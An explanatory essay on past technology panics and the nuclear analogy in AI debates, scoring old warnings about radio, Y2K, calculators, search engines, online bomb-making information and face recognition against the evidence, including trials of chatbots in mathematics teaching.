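# Past Technology Panics and the Nuclear Comparison in Debates about AI

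## What is a technology panic, and how can a warning be tested?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw opposite lessons from the history of other technologies. Some point out that earlier generations feared calculators, search engines, public encryption and the tools that security researchers use to break into computers. They say that little of what people feared happened, and that the same will probably be true of AI. Others compare AI with nuclear weapons, where early warnings were about a real danger. Each side can pick the cases that suit it. To judge either argument, we need to know what counts as a false alarm and how to tell it from a warning that failed to come true only because people acted on it.

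The main concept is the moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in 1972 in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the British reaction to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group or thing as a threat to their society's values. The media stereotype it, editors, politicians and religious leaders propose remedies, and the concern eventually fades. Later writers extended the idea to new media, and *Social media and moral panics* groups today's worries with earlier ones about penny dreadfuls, pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties".

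Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, defines a technology panic as a time when intense worry about a certain technology grips the general population. That definition includes cases where people were right to worry. A narrower definition is more useful, in which a technology panic occurs when a wave of public alarm about a new technology goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Anyone who calls an episode a panic then has to show what people knew at the time and how far the alarm went beyond it. Hindsight alone can't settle the matter, because people can panic about something that later turns out to be harmful, and a careful warning can turn out to be wrong.

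### How a panic runs its course

Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. The cycle has four stages. In the first, panic creation, a technology spreads quickly, especially among children, and adults connect it with whatever already troubles them. Her opening example is radio. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. The director of the Child Study Association of America complained in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

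In the second stage, which Orben calls political outsourcing, politicians win credit for standing up for children and hand the search for answers to scientists. Comic books illustrate this stage better than radio, because by Orben's account scientists played only a small part in the radio debate. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to children's maladjustment. Legislators used his thesis to restrict what comics could contain, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

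The third stage is wheel reinvention. Researchers lack a shared theory, so they ask whether each new device causes addiction, violence or loneliness, just as their predecessors asked about the last one. They start by treating the device as a single thing that affects all children alike, and only later distinguish between ages, kinds of content and reasons for use. One researcher was already asking in 1941 how a child's age changed the effect of radio, but the work started over when television arrived. By the fourth stage, the findings are too late to guide policy, the technology is hard to change because so much else depends on it, and attention shifts to a newer one.

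Orben adds that in none of her cases did evidence calm the public; people just moved on. The fading of a fear is therefore weak evidence that the fear was mistaken, which matters for anyone who wants to list radio, comics and television as false alarms. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology lowers people's belief that it corrupts the young, which gives a psychological reason why fears fade. This is a fair reason to distrust one's own unease about a new gadget, but it does not show that the gadget is safe, and Orben herself thinks it is only a matter of time before someone invents a truly harmful technology.

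### Three kinds of warning

Preston complained that a technology weakened its users' minds, and people worried about calculators for the same reason. Other warnings are about technology arming wrongdoers, such as criminals or hostile states. A third kind is that a technology could cause a catastrophe, a harm so large or so hard to reverse that society gets no second chance. Lists of past panics tend to group these warnings together, although they call for quite different responses.

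Only the danger of arming wrongdoers and the danger of catastrophe are reasons to withhold a technology. If a device makes pupils worse at arithmetic, the harm falls mainly on its users and builds up slowly. Teachers can measure it while it is still small, and a school can put the device away for part of the day. A tool that helps burglars harms people who never chose to use it, and once burglars have a copy, rules about proper use won't stop them. With a catastrophe, waiting for conclusive evidence may mean waiting for the event itself. The distinction is not exact, because a technology's effect on its users can also lead them to hurt others. In the mid-twentieth century, American critics of television believed that it made young viewers violent, but a rule about programmes would have answered that worry without keeping television sets off the market.

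### Two ways of arguing from the past

People who bring up calculators also make a different kind of argument from those who bring up the atomic bomb. Theirs is a track-record argument: earlier warnings about other technologies were false, so this one is probably false. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a cautious version of it, citing "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones and suggesting that at least some current concerns about AI may subside in the same way.

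An argument of this kind relies on a base rate, the share of past warnings that proved right. The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of cases chosen for the count. Suppose, for illustration, that two of twenty past warnings came true, a base rate of 10 per cent. If fifteen of the twenty concerned children's entertainment, and both true warnings were among the other five, the better figure for a new warning unrelated to children's entertainment is two in five, or 40 per cent. The track-record argument therefore assumes that the new warning belongs with the old ones and that the old ones were false, although some may only have been forgotten, or the harm may have been prevented. Even a sound base rate of 10 per cent would not justify ignoring a warning if the loss were large enough, just as people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

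The comparison with the bomb is a structural analogy, an argument that two technologies will behave alike because they share the features that produced the outcome in the first case. The number of precedents doesn't matter, and a single good one can be enough. For the argument to hold, the shared features must have caused the earlier outcome, and nothing particular to the new case may cancel their effect.

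Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials the uses of history at Harvard, proposed in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that people list the similarities and differences between a past case and the present before drawing a lesson from it. One of their cases is the swine-flu scare of 1976, when American officials had the influenza of 1918 in mind and began a national vaccination programme against an epidemic that never came.

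The check can be applied to Orben's own comparison of radio with social media. Both spread quickly, were used for long hours, including by children, and prompted talk of addiction. But every listener to a radio drama heard the same broadcast. Online products change from day to day and adapt to the individual, as J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University points out in a statement from the University of Cambridge. Whether that difference matters depends on the harm. Radio is a decent precedent if social media hurts children by keeping them from sleep, but its history has almost no bearing if the harm comes from showing each child the material to which that child is most vulnerable.

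### Five questions, tried on the year-2000 bug

A warning has to be specific enough to fail before anyone can score it. Five questions bring this out:

1. What harm did the warning describe, and how was it supposed to come about?
2. How large would the harm be? A warning that allows for any size cannot turn out wrong.
3. By when? Without a date, a failed prediction can always become a late one.
4. Compared with what? The harm that counts is the marginal risk, the part that the technology adds to what people could already do or already suffered.
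5. Did anyone act to prevent it?

The last question is the hardest because of the prevention paradox, in which a warning that leads to effective precautions looks false afterwards because the harm does not occur. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage, and the habit persisted. Programs that subtract or sort such dates go wrong when the dates fall in different centuries. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes the case of Mary Bandar of Winona, who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992, when she was 104. Her record gave her year of birth as "88", and subtracting that from 92 gave an age of 4.

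So the warning described a mechanism that anyone could check, and it came with a date. It was much weaker on how serious the effects would be. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*), a range that would have fitted almost any outcome.

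The Y2K bug caused mostly minor disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), counted hundreds of faults, most of them quickly corrected. Medicare payments went out late, some credit-card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system lost some of its function. A few errors were more serious. According to an article in the Gulf Times, a medical system began to miscalculate in January 2000, and staff wrongly told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. By then, American government and business had spent about $100 billion on repairs.

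The committee judged the money well spent. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work of some 170 countries, added that the full extent of the threat "will never be known" because people had fixed the most critical systems. The economist Quiggin (2004) objected in *The Y2K scare* that officials could credit the repairs with any quiet outcome, including one that would have been quiet anyway. Both points are correct, so the prevention paradox alone cannot justify a warning when the predicted harm did not occur. Justifying it also requires separate evidence that the precautions had an effect.

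Tests carried out before 2000 provide some evidence about the Y2K warning. In 1997 Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks forward to 31 December 1999, and, as Thomas relates, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those had faults, or roughly three devices, though Kraft classed all its controllers as critical to food safety. Both companies found real faults in time. Other tests suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips (the processors inside equipment such as lifts and power plants) would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate Special Committee had an estimate of 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower.

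The other evidence comes from places that prepared less for Y2K. Quiggin observes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, that Eastern Europe made almost no effort, and that neither suffered noticeably. He concludes that most of the spending was wasted and that "fix on failure", repairing things when they broke, would have been enough for all but a few vital systems. He is right that the authorities hardly asked the "compared with what" question.

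Quiggin's figures are open to dispute. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* objects that the small sum often quoted for Italy, £1.6 million, covered only the running costs of its co-ordination effort. The International Y2K Cooperation Center argues that late starters paid less for the same work because automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. That explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, since the Center's own index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Quiggin also argues that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, because forecasters had expected about a third of all failures in 1999 and no critical system failed that year. But many organisations had been repairing their systems for years by then, so his argument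 supports stopping in mid-1999 better than it supports never having started.

The market research firm IDC estimated that overstating the problem cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. That is a little over a fifth of the $320 billion IDC estimated for all Y2K spending, well short of Quiggin's "most". All of these judges had a stake in the verdict. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K business, the committee and the Center were assessing their own work, and Quiggin had been a sceptic in print since 1998. Still, the evidence points to a mixed verdict. The fault was real, and repairs prevented some costly failures, but the fear for power grids and other infrastructure went far beyond what the chips could have caused. Nobody has established how much of the spending was necessary. Y2K is therefore a poor example of either a false alarm or an averted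 disaster.

### When the evidence comes late

The Y2K deadline forced an answer, but most warnings have no such date, and the technology may change before the research is finished. Orben and Matias (2025) examine this problem for products from social media to AI in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*. Companies release products to enormous numbers of people and leave much of the safety research to outside scientists, who lack money and data. As a result, good causal evidence doesn't arrive in time, and according to Orben and Matias, the companies cite its absence as a reason not to regulate them.

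Scientists also sometimes treat "not shown to be harmful" as "shown to be harmless". Observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to give small, conflicting or null results. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that summaries of this literature usually favour the trials and often conclude that the concerns are overstated. A null result counts against a warning only to the extent that the study could have detected the harm. If nobody has run such a study, the warning should be scored as "unresolved".

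Orben and Matias want policymakers to accept "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold of proof for starting to test a remedy, and to lower it further when a company obstructs research. Preston's figures on radio addiction might have met this threshold in 1941, which is an obvious objection to the proposal. But meeting it would have led to a trial of some limit on radio dramas, with children's sleep and nerves as the measure. A trial would have been much less disruptive than a ban, and it would have produced evidence on a question that the public dropped without answering.

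## Did calculators harm children's arithmetic?

Researchers ran dozens of trials on pocket calculators, whereas nobody ran the trial that might have settled the argument about radio dramas. Calculators are therefore an unusually well-documented case of a technology that people warned would weaken its users' minds. Shops sold them freely throughout, and the argument was only about whether pupils should use them in lessons and examinations.

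### What the critics expected

In the mid-1970s a pocket calculator cost $20 to $40. Pendleton, in *Calculators in the Classroom*, recorded early objections that children wouldn't be able to count if the batteries went dead and that the machine would make pencil-and-paper arithmetic obsolete. Some of the doubters were teachers. For *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974), the editorial panel of *The Mathematics Teacher* surveyed teachers, mathematicians and laymen, and 72 per cent opposed giving every seventh-grader (aged 12 or 13) a calculator. Some objected to the cost. Others expected pupils to depend on it as a crutch, or thought that their minds "would get lazy". Yet 96 per cent of the sample agreed that calculators would make room for more realistic problems. One respondent remarked that people don't carry a calculator at all times, which was true in 1974 but no longer is.

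In April 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the American teachers' professional body, published *An Agenda for Action*, its programme for the decade. *An Agenda for Action* called on schools to "take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers at all grade levels". But it also conceded that much of the teaching in the early grades must be done without calculators, so that children acquire number concepts and skills directly. Critics tended to overlook this passage, which Suydam (1981) reprinted in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*.

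The council had surveyed opinion beforehand and knew that the public was more cautious about calculators than it was. Suydam reports that 88 per cent of the parents and school board members in that survey wanted pupils to learn the paper methods before using calculators, as did 67 per cent of the educators. In a separate survey of 194 Missouri teachers, 84 per cent said that schools should make calculators available to children, but 43 per cent thought that using one would make pupils worse at computing. Most of these people accepted the device itself but disagreed about the age at which a child should get it. A national assessment found that 75 per cent of 9-year-olds already owned a calculator or could use someone else's.

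### The picket of 1986

The best-known episode in the dispute is a protest by mathematics teachers against calculators. The story still circulates on social media, often with a photograph of the placards. Mathematical Mysteries' *History* draws the usual lesson that people often fear new tools before they get used to them.

A small group of teachers did protest outside the council's annual conference in Washington in April 1986, as *Math: Pure and Applied Backed* (Rothman, 1986) reported on 16 April. A recent online video, *Math Teachers Stage a Calculated Protest Over Calculator Use in Elementary Classrooms*, dates the protest to 3 April and puts the number of picketers at about 20. Press reports from the time support the month and the small turnout, but not the specific date or number.

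The usual moral doesn't fit the picketers well. They objected to a new council policy that called for calculators at all grade levels "in classwork, homework, and evaluation", and one of their signs read "Turn off until upper grades". Their leader, John Saxon, was a mathematics teacher who had become a publisher of textbooks built on regular drill, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*) that calculators had a place in high school and perhaps in junior high. According to the video, the council's president-elect, John Dossey, said that he too had in mind children who already knew their "math facts", which would put the two sides closer together than the signs suggest.

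Saxon's predictions were much more extreme than his demands. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *The great calculator debate*, that he saw "a tremendous potential for destruction" of pupils' skills. In the Los Angeles Times, he warned that children who missed number sense at the right age would "always be crippled". The council's supporters wanted pupils to use calculators only for skills they had already mastered, and Saxon's more practical objection was that this would be hard to enforce. He said that as a boy he would have taken the calculator into the cloakroom. Diane Harvey, an Ohio teacher who joined the picket, said she could not watch 30 youngsters at once.

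Schools were already cautious. According to The Christian Science Monitor, fewer than half of mathematics teachers taught with calculators in 1986, and often only to let pupils check answers. Arlington County in Virginia had adopted fairly strict rules for the early grades. In 1988 the council asked the heads of state school systems to endorse calculators in classes and examinations. *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988) reports that they backed the policy after the longest debate of their meeting, but added that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills".

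Some places introduced calculators but still tested arithmetic without them. Education Week (1987) reported that Chicago handed out calculators in grades 4 to 8 and planned to test pupils every quarter, once without calculators for computation and once with them for harder problems. Nationally, change was slow. *Calculators and Computers*, a federal statistical report from NCES, shows that in the early 1990s teachers let only 2 per cent of fourth-graders and 34 per cent of eighth-graders use calculators in tests, and that 47 per cent of fourth-graders never had to use one in mathematics class.

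### What the trials measured

Chicago's two kinds of test, with and without calculators, matter for interpreting the research. Scores on tests with calculators reflect the pupil and the machine together, so only tests without them show what pupils can do alone, which was the critics' concern. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, found gains in computation mainly where pupils could also use the calculator in the test. It found little evidence that calculators improved pupils' grasp of concepts.

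Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's larger 1986 review, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, covered 79 studies. The typical study compared classes that used calculators with classes that did not. To combine the results in a meta-analysis, Hembree and Dessart divided the difference between the two groups' average scores in each study by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. This put tests of different lengths and difficulty on one scale, where a difference of 0.2 would lift an average pupil from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

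About half of the studies had found no significant difference, but the combined results favoured calculators. When teachers used calculators alongside traditional instruction, average pupils became better at paper-and-pencil arithmetic in every grade except the fourth (age 9 or 10), where sustained use appeared to hold back their basic skills.

The fourth-grade result could be due to chance, since a review that looks at each grade separately has about a dozen chances to find a harmful effect. A later experiment on calculators and multiplication in elementary schools, by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz of Vanderbilt University, makes that less likely. Education Week (2008) reports that calculators made no difference to children who already knew their multiplication well, while those who struggled with it did worse. Fourth-graders are often still learning multiplication and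 long division, so a calculator may replace the practice they need. In Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), Rittle-Johnson advised that children should first learn to calculate for themselves and that afterwards a calculator is fine "even for basic multiplication facts", a position most of the picketers could have accepted.

Aimee Ellington published another meta-analysis in 2003, covering 54 studies, titled *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved in computation and problem solving. Results were mixed when pupils were tested without calculators, but she found no case in which calculators had hindered the development of skills. More recently, Jamaal Young of the University of Texas pooled three decades of meta-analyses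 on technology in mathematics teaching. Tools that do computation for pupils had the largest positive effects, according to a summary by NCM, the Swedish national centre for mathematics education. Young's categories are broad, however, and a result for computational tools in general doesn't show whether nine-year-olds should use calculators. NCTM, which was a party to the dispute, goes further in its research brief *Calculator Use*, which says that calculators do not contribute to any negative outcomes for skill. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fourth-grade result.

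The critics' better objection was that the trials were short. Nobody knew what would happen once calculators became a habit, and by the time anyone could have found out, few children had grown up without them. Comparisons between countries are a poor substitute. The Christian Science Monitor's *Calculators in class* (2000) noted that eighth-graders in Japan, Korea and Belgium, three of the five top performers, rarely or never used calculators, whereas many pupils used them daily in the United States and in 10 of 11 countries with below-average scores. But those countries also differ in their curricula and teacher training. Within the United States the correlation ran the other way, with NCES figures showing that more proficient pupils got more opportunities to use calculators, but neither correlation is much evidence of cause.

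Some later policy moved closer to the critics' position. In 2014 England removed calculators from the national mathematics tests at the end of primary school. That decision concerned which skills to examine and doesn't show that calculators had done damage. In an earlier English row over a supposed calculator ban, members of the official task force told Tes, an education magazine, that a press release had distorted their report. One said that children should learn both to do mental arithmetic and to use calculators properly.

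### Is a chatbot "a calculator for words"?

People who want schools to accept chatbots sometimes call them "a calculator for words". The College Board, which runs the American SAT examination, similarly argues that educators eventually embraced calculators and that comfort with AI will one day matter just as much for pupils' futures. The comparison has some merit, since both machines take over work that teachers used to set as practice, but they leave quite different work for the pupil to do.

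Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £40 coat by 15 per cent, then takes another 10 per cent off the reduced price. A pupil with a calculator still has to see that the second cut applies to £34, which gives £30.60. If she adds the two percentages and takes 25 per cent off, the calculator will do that sum correctly and give £30, and her teacher can spot the misunderstanding. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question and copy out the working. Henry Kepner, then president of the council, said in The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* that the calculator comes in "once the student has made the strategic decision" about what to do with the numbers. A chatbot can make that decision for the pupil, in mathematics and in other subjects.

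Calculators are also more reliable than chatbots. A working calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so a pupil loses little by trusting it. A chatbot can produce a fluent solution that contains a mistake, and a pupil who has relied on the chatbot may not have learned the skill needed to find the mistake. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why learning still matters when the machine can do the work. Chatbots have become much better at school mathematics since that paper's experiment, which weakens the point about errors, but a pupil who always lets the chatbot choose the method still gets no practice in choosing one.

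They ran that experiment, a randomized controlled trial, at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that it involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms, over four ninety-minute sessions. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researchers' business school, describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Afterwards everyone took a test on the material without help.

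| Group | Practice problems solved, against control | Later test without help, against control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | about the same |

The figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In both AI groups, practice scores poorly reflected what pupils had learned. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils with GPT Base used it as a "crutch", the same word that teachers had used about calculators in 1974. The tutoring version removed most of the harm, which suggests that the way the software answered mattered more than whether pupils had AI. But pupils with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those who worked alone and learned no more, so the trial gives little support for AI tutoring either. It covered one school and one subject over a short period, and it cannot show whether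 the loss would last.

Later work mostly points the same way, but it is less settled. According to FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* adds to the evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. It has not been peer reviewed. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, another draft paper from the same month, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a Turkish chain of private schools. Alp Sungu, who worked on both this study and the earlier Turkish trial, told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, with poor results. The possible harm here comes from teachers' use of AI rather than pupils', so the study should not count as a repeat of the first trial.

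Even Microsoft, which sells AI, accepts the main finding. Its research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), acknowledges that general-purpose chatbots can damage critical thinking when pupils use them without scaffolding, meaning support that makes them do part of the work themselves. Scaffolding is easier to recommend than to enforce. A school can provide an AI tutor that won't give answers, but a pupil who wants them can open an ordinary chatbot on a phone while doing homework.

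### How the calculator warning scores

The critics did well on the first of the five scoring questions because they named a harm, weaker arithmetic on paper, and a cause, lost practice. They did worse on size and date. Saxon's warning about "crippled" children gave no number or deadline, and the trials showed nothing close to harm on that scale. The strongest part of the record is the comparison with existing practice, which the Y2K authorities hardly made, because researchers tested calculator classes against ordinary ones.

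Teachers' caution may have prevented some harm, but nobody has shown how much. Many schools kept calculators out of the early grades or allowed them only for checking, and Hembree and Dessart's favourable result was for calculators used alongside traditional teaching. The trials therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a school gave six-year-olds calculators and dropped arithmetic drill.

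The warning that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic was wrong as a general prediction. It was partly right about children who had not yet learned to calculate, and the evidence for that was available early. In May 1986, a month after the picket, the council's own supporters were citing studies in which calculators did no harm "except in the fourth grade". Saxon's talk of destruction went beyond the evidence and fits the definition of a technology panic. The request to wait until the upper grades was more cautious than the trial results warranted for most ages, but it was consistent with the results for fourth grade. People who cite calculators to dismiss worries about chatbots are relying on results from pupils who already had the skill, while the Turkish pupils were still learning it.

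## What was feared from search engines, and what came of it?

People had several fears about online search, and these turned out differently from one another. Some critics thought that instant answers would weaken memory and attention, much as calculators were said to weaken arithmetic. Others feared that search would help wrongdoers, by letting anyone find instructions for violence or letting a stranger identify people from a photograph. People who think that fears of new tools are overdone often cite search engines alongside calculators, but even if search did little harm to memory, that is weak evidence about whether it helped wrongdoers.

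### Memory and attention

The best-known warning about memory and attention came from the writer Nicholas Carr (2008) in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay in The Atlantic. He reported that his concentration had begun to drift after two or three pages of a book, and he blamed a decade of searching and surfing. He argued that the adult brain keeps rewiring itself, so people who practise skimming get better at skimming and worse at sustained reading. His friends had similar complaints, and one pathologist told him he could no longer read *War and Peace*. Carr admitted that "anecdotes alone don't prove much" and that the definitive experiments were still to come.

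His best evidence was a University College London study of computer logs from two research sites. Visitors hopped between sources, typically read no more than a page or two before leaving, and rarely came back. The logs are real evidence of how people behaved online, but there are no comparable records of how scholars read printed journals, which they presumably skimmed too.

Carr also anticipated the track-record argument. He recalled that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared that writing would make people forgetful, and that a fifteenth-century humanist thought printed books would make men less studious. Carr thought that writing often did have the effects Socrates feared, but that Socrates overlooked its benefits. Feifer (2018), in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, used The Atlantic's cover as an example of fear-mongering and argued that the impact of an innovation is "almost never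 as bad as predicted". Carr and Feifer can both be right, because a technology can cause harm and still be worth having. A tally of past warnings should therefore record separately whether the harm happened and whether people were glad of the technology.

Three years after Carr's essay, the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the first well-known experiments, in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). They suspected that people had come to rely on the internet as they rely on each other in what Wegner called transactive memory, where couples and colleagues divide up what they need to remember. A husband doesn't memorise birthdays, for example, if he knows he can ask his wife.

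The first of their four experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered a block of easy or difficult trivia questions and then, while holding a six-digit number in memory, pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was blue or red. Only some of the words were related to computers, such as "Google" or "browser". If a word is already on someone's mind, its meaning distracts them and they take longer to name its colour. The students were slower with the computer words, especially after difficult questions. The other experiments tested memory directly. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. When the computer did save the statements, people often remembered the folder better than the wording.

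Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, including one of Sparrow's. They chose the first study in each paper that reported a significant effect, so they tested the colour-naming task, not the memory experiments. They found no significant effect with 234 participants, compared with 46 in the original. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and had asked people to memorise one number per block rather than one per word. She also pointed out that she had collected her data in 2006, so some of the computer words were out of date. The replication team had asked the original researchers for materials beforehand but received none.

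The psychologist Guido Hesselmann then repeated the experiment with Sparrow's objections in mind, in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020). He used newer words that he had tested for their association with the internet, showed each word once and gave a new number every time. After easy questions, participants took an average of 901 milliseconds for internet words and 830 for other words, a gap of 71. The original result predicted a wider gap after hard questions, but the averages were nearly equal, at 821 and 825 milliseconds. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The sample was small and partly made up of the student experimenters' friends and families, but after two failed replications there seems little reason to believe the original result.

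The memory experiments have held up somewhat better. The Hechinger Report describes a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science where researchers reported repeated failures to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. In 2021, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz did find the effect, but only when a practice round had first shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out that Sparrow's study had no such round, so it's unclear why the later one needed it. Still, the condition makes sense, because people who trust a machine to store something make less effort to remember it, as they do when they write a shopping list.

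The latest meta-analysis on the Google effect, Gong and Yang's *Google effects on memory* (2024), is more favourable to the critics. It combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and found a moderate average effect. But the individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, the scale that the calculator reviews used. A difference of 4.38 would put the average member of one group beyond nearly everyone in the other, which is hard to believe of a memory effect. The studies also measured different things. One of the largest averages, 0.91, was for "cognitive self-esteem", which is how clever and well-informed people feel, not how much they have forgotten. For the category that Gong and Yang call cognitive measurement, the range of plausible values included zero. The overall average therefore doesn't show how much memory anyone has lost through searching.

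Carr's own complaint was about attention to long texts, which none of this tests. There are many studies of attention, but the evidence is weak. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered more than 500 studies and found small but consistent associations between using several media at once and everyday lapses of attention. About three quarters of the studies in their main group observed people only once, so these studies often can't show whether screens cause distraction or distractible people use more screens. Žnidarič and colleagues searched only for harms and acknowledge that this rules out any claim about the net effect.

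In older people, by contrast, using digital technology is associated with less cognitive impairment. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025), which covered observational studies of more than 400,000 adults, found that the odds of impairment were 58 per cent lower among users. People in cognitive decline may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern, but the association remained after adjustment for health, income and education. The finding is at least some evidence against the claim that search engines cause general mental decline.

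Commercial interests have added to the alarm. The phrase "digital amnesia" came from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity firm that sells antivirus software. The firm surveyed people about their reliance on phones, then drew attention to how few of them backed up their data or used antivirus software.

On the five scoring questions, Carr named a harm and a mechanism but no size or date. His warning about attention is best scored as unresolved. As for memory, people probably do make less effort to remember what they trust a machine to store, but nobody has shown that their ability to remember gets worse. Similarly, *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical review which argues that handing tasks to AI can erode particular learned skills, but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient.

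### Dangerous instructions

The fear that people would find instructions for violence online is older than Google, which was founded in 1998. On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Three weeks later a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on bomb-making information on the internet (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The availability of bomb-making information on the Internet*, 1997). Few Americans were online at the time. Senators were reacting to a new way of publishing, and search engines later made what people published much easier to find.

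Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joseph Biden added a provision to the Antiterrorism Act of 1996 that required the Attorney General to study how available bomb-making information was, how far terrorists had used it, and whether existing law was enough. According to a White House summary, the Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, the Attorney General also had to assess Feinstein's proposal to restrict this information, and suggested changes to the proposal to address free speech concerns.

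The Justice Department reported in April 1997 that terrorist "cookbooks" were easy to get, "on the Internet and elsewhere", and that criminals had used them and would continue to do so. "Elsewhere" included libraries and mail-order publishers, which had supplied such manuals for years, so the department could more easily show that the information was dangerous than that the internet had made matters worse. The journalist Declan McCullagh (1997), in *Bombs Away*, accused the White House of "Internet fear-mongering" and objected to its warning that recipes were now open to anyone "with a modem".

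Restricting bomb-making information was legally difficult because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much dangerous speech. The Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) distinguished between people who advocate crime, people who publish lawfully obtained information to the public, and people who pass on information as part of helping someone commit a crime. The government has much more freedom to punish someone who helps a particular criminal than someone who publishes to everybody.

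Congress wrote this distinction into a 1999 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law makes it a crime to teach or distribute such information if the person doing so either intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Passing the law took three Congresses, partly because of the free-speech concerns. General publication remains legal, so a stranger can still post a manual without such intent, and a search engine can still list it.

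Congress took the warning seriously for four years, then decided against trying to remove the information. The outcome is harder to judge than either side suggests. Some attackers did learn from the internet. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, used instructions from an online magazine published by al-Qaeda. But nobody has a good estimate of how many attackers who used online instructions would have managed with a printed manual, or would have given up. Almost everyone in rich countries gained access to instructions, and bombing did not become a common crime there, which suggests that a lack of instructions had not been what stopped most people. The internet may still have helped a few people who would otherwise have failed.

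### The face search that Google withheld

The fear of exposure came partly from inside the industry. At a conference in 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built a tool that could identify people from a photograph of their face, and had withheld it. He said it was, as far as he knew, the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop, and that people could use it "in a very bad way". Schmidt was warning against a product that his company understood and had commercial reasons to release.

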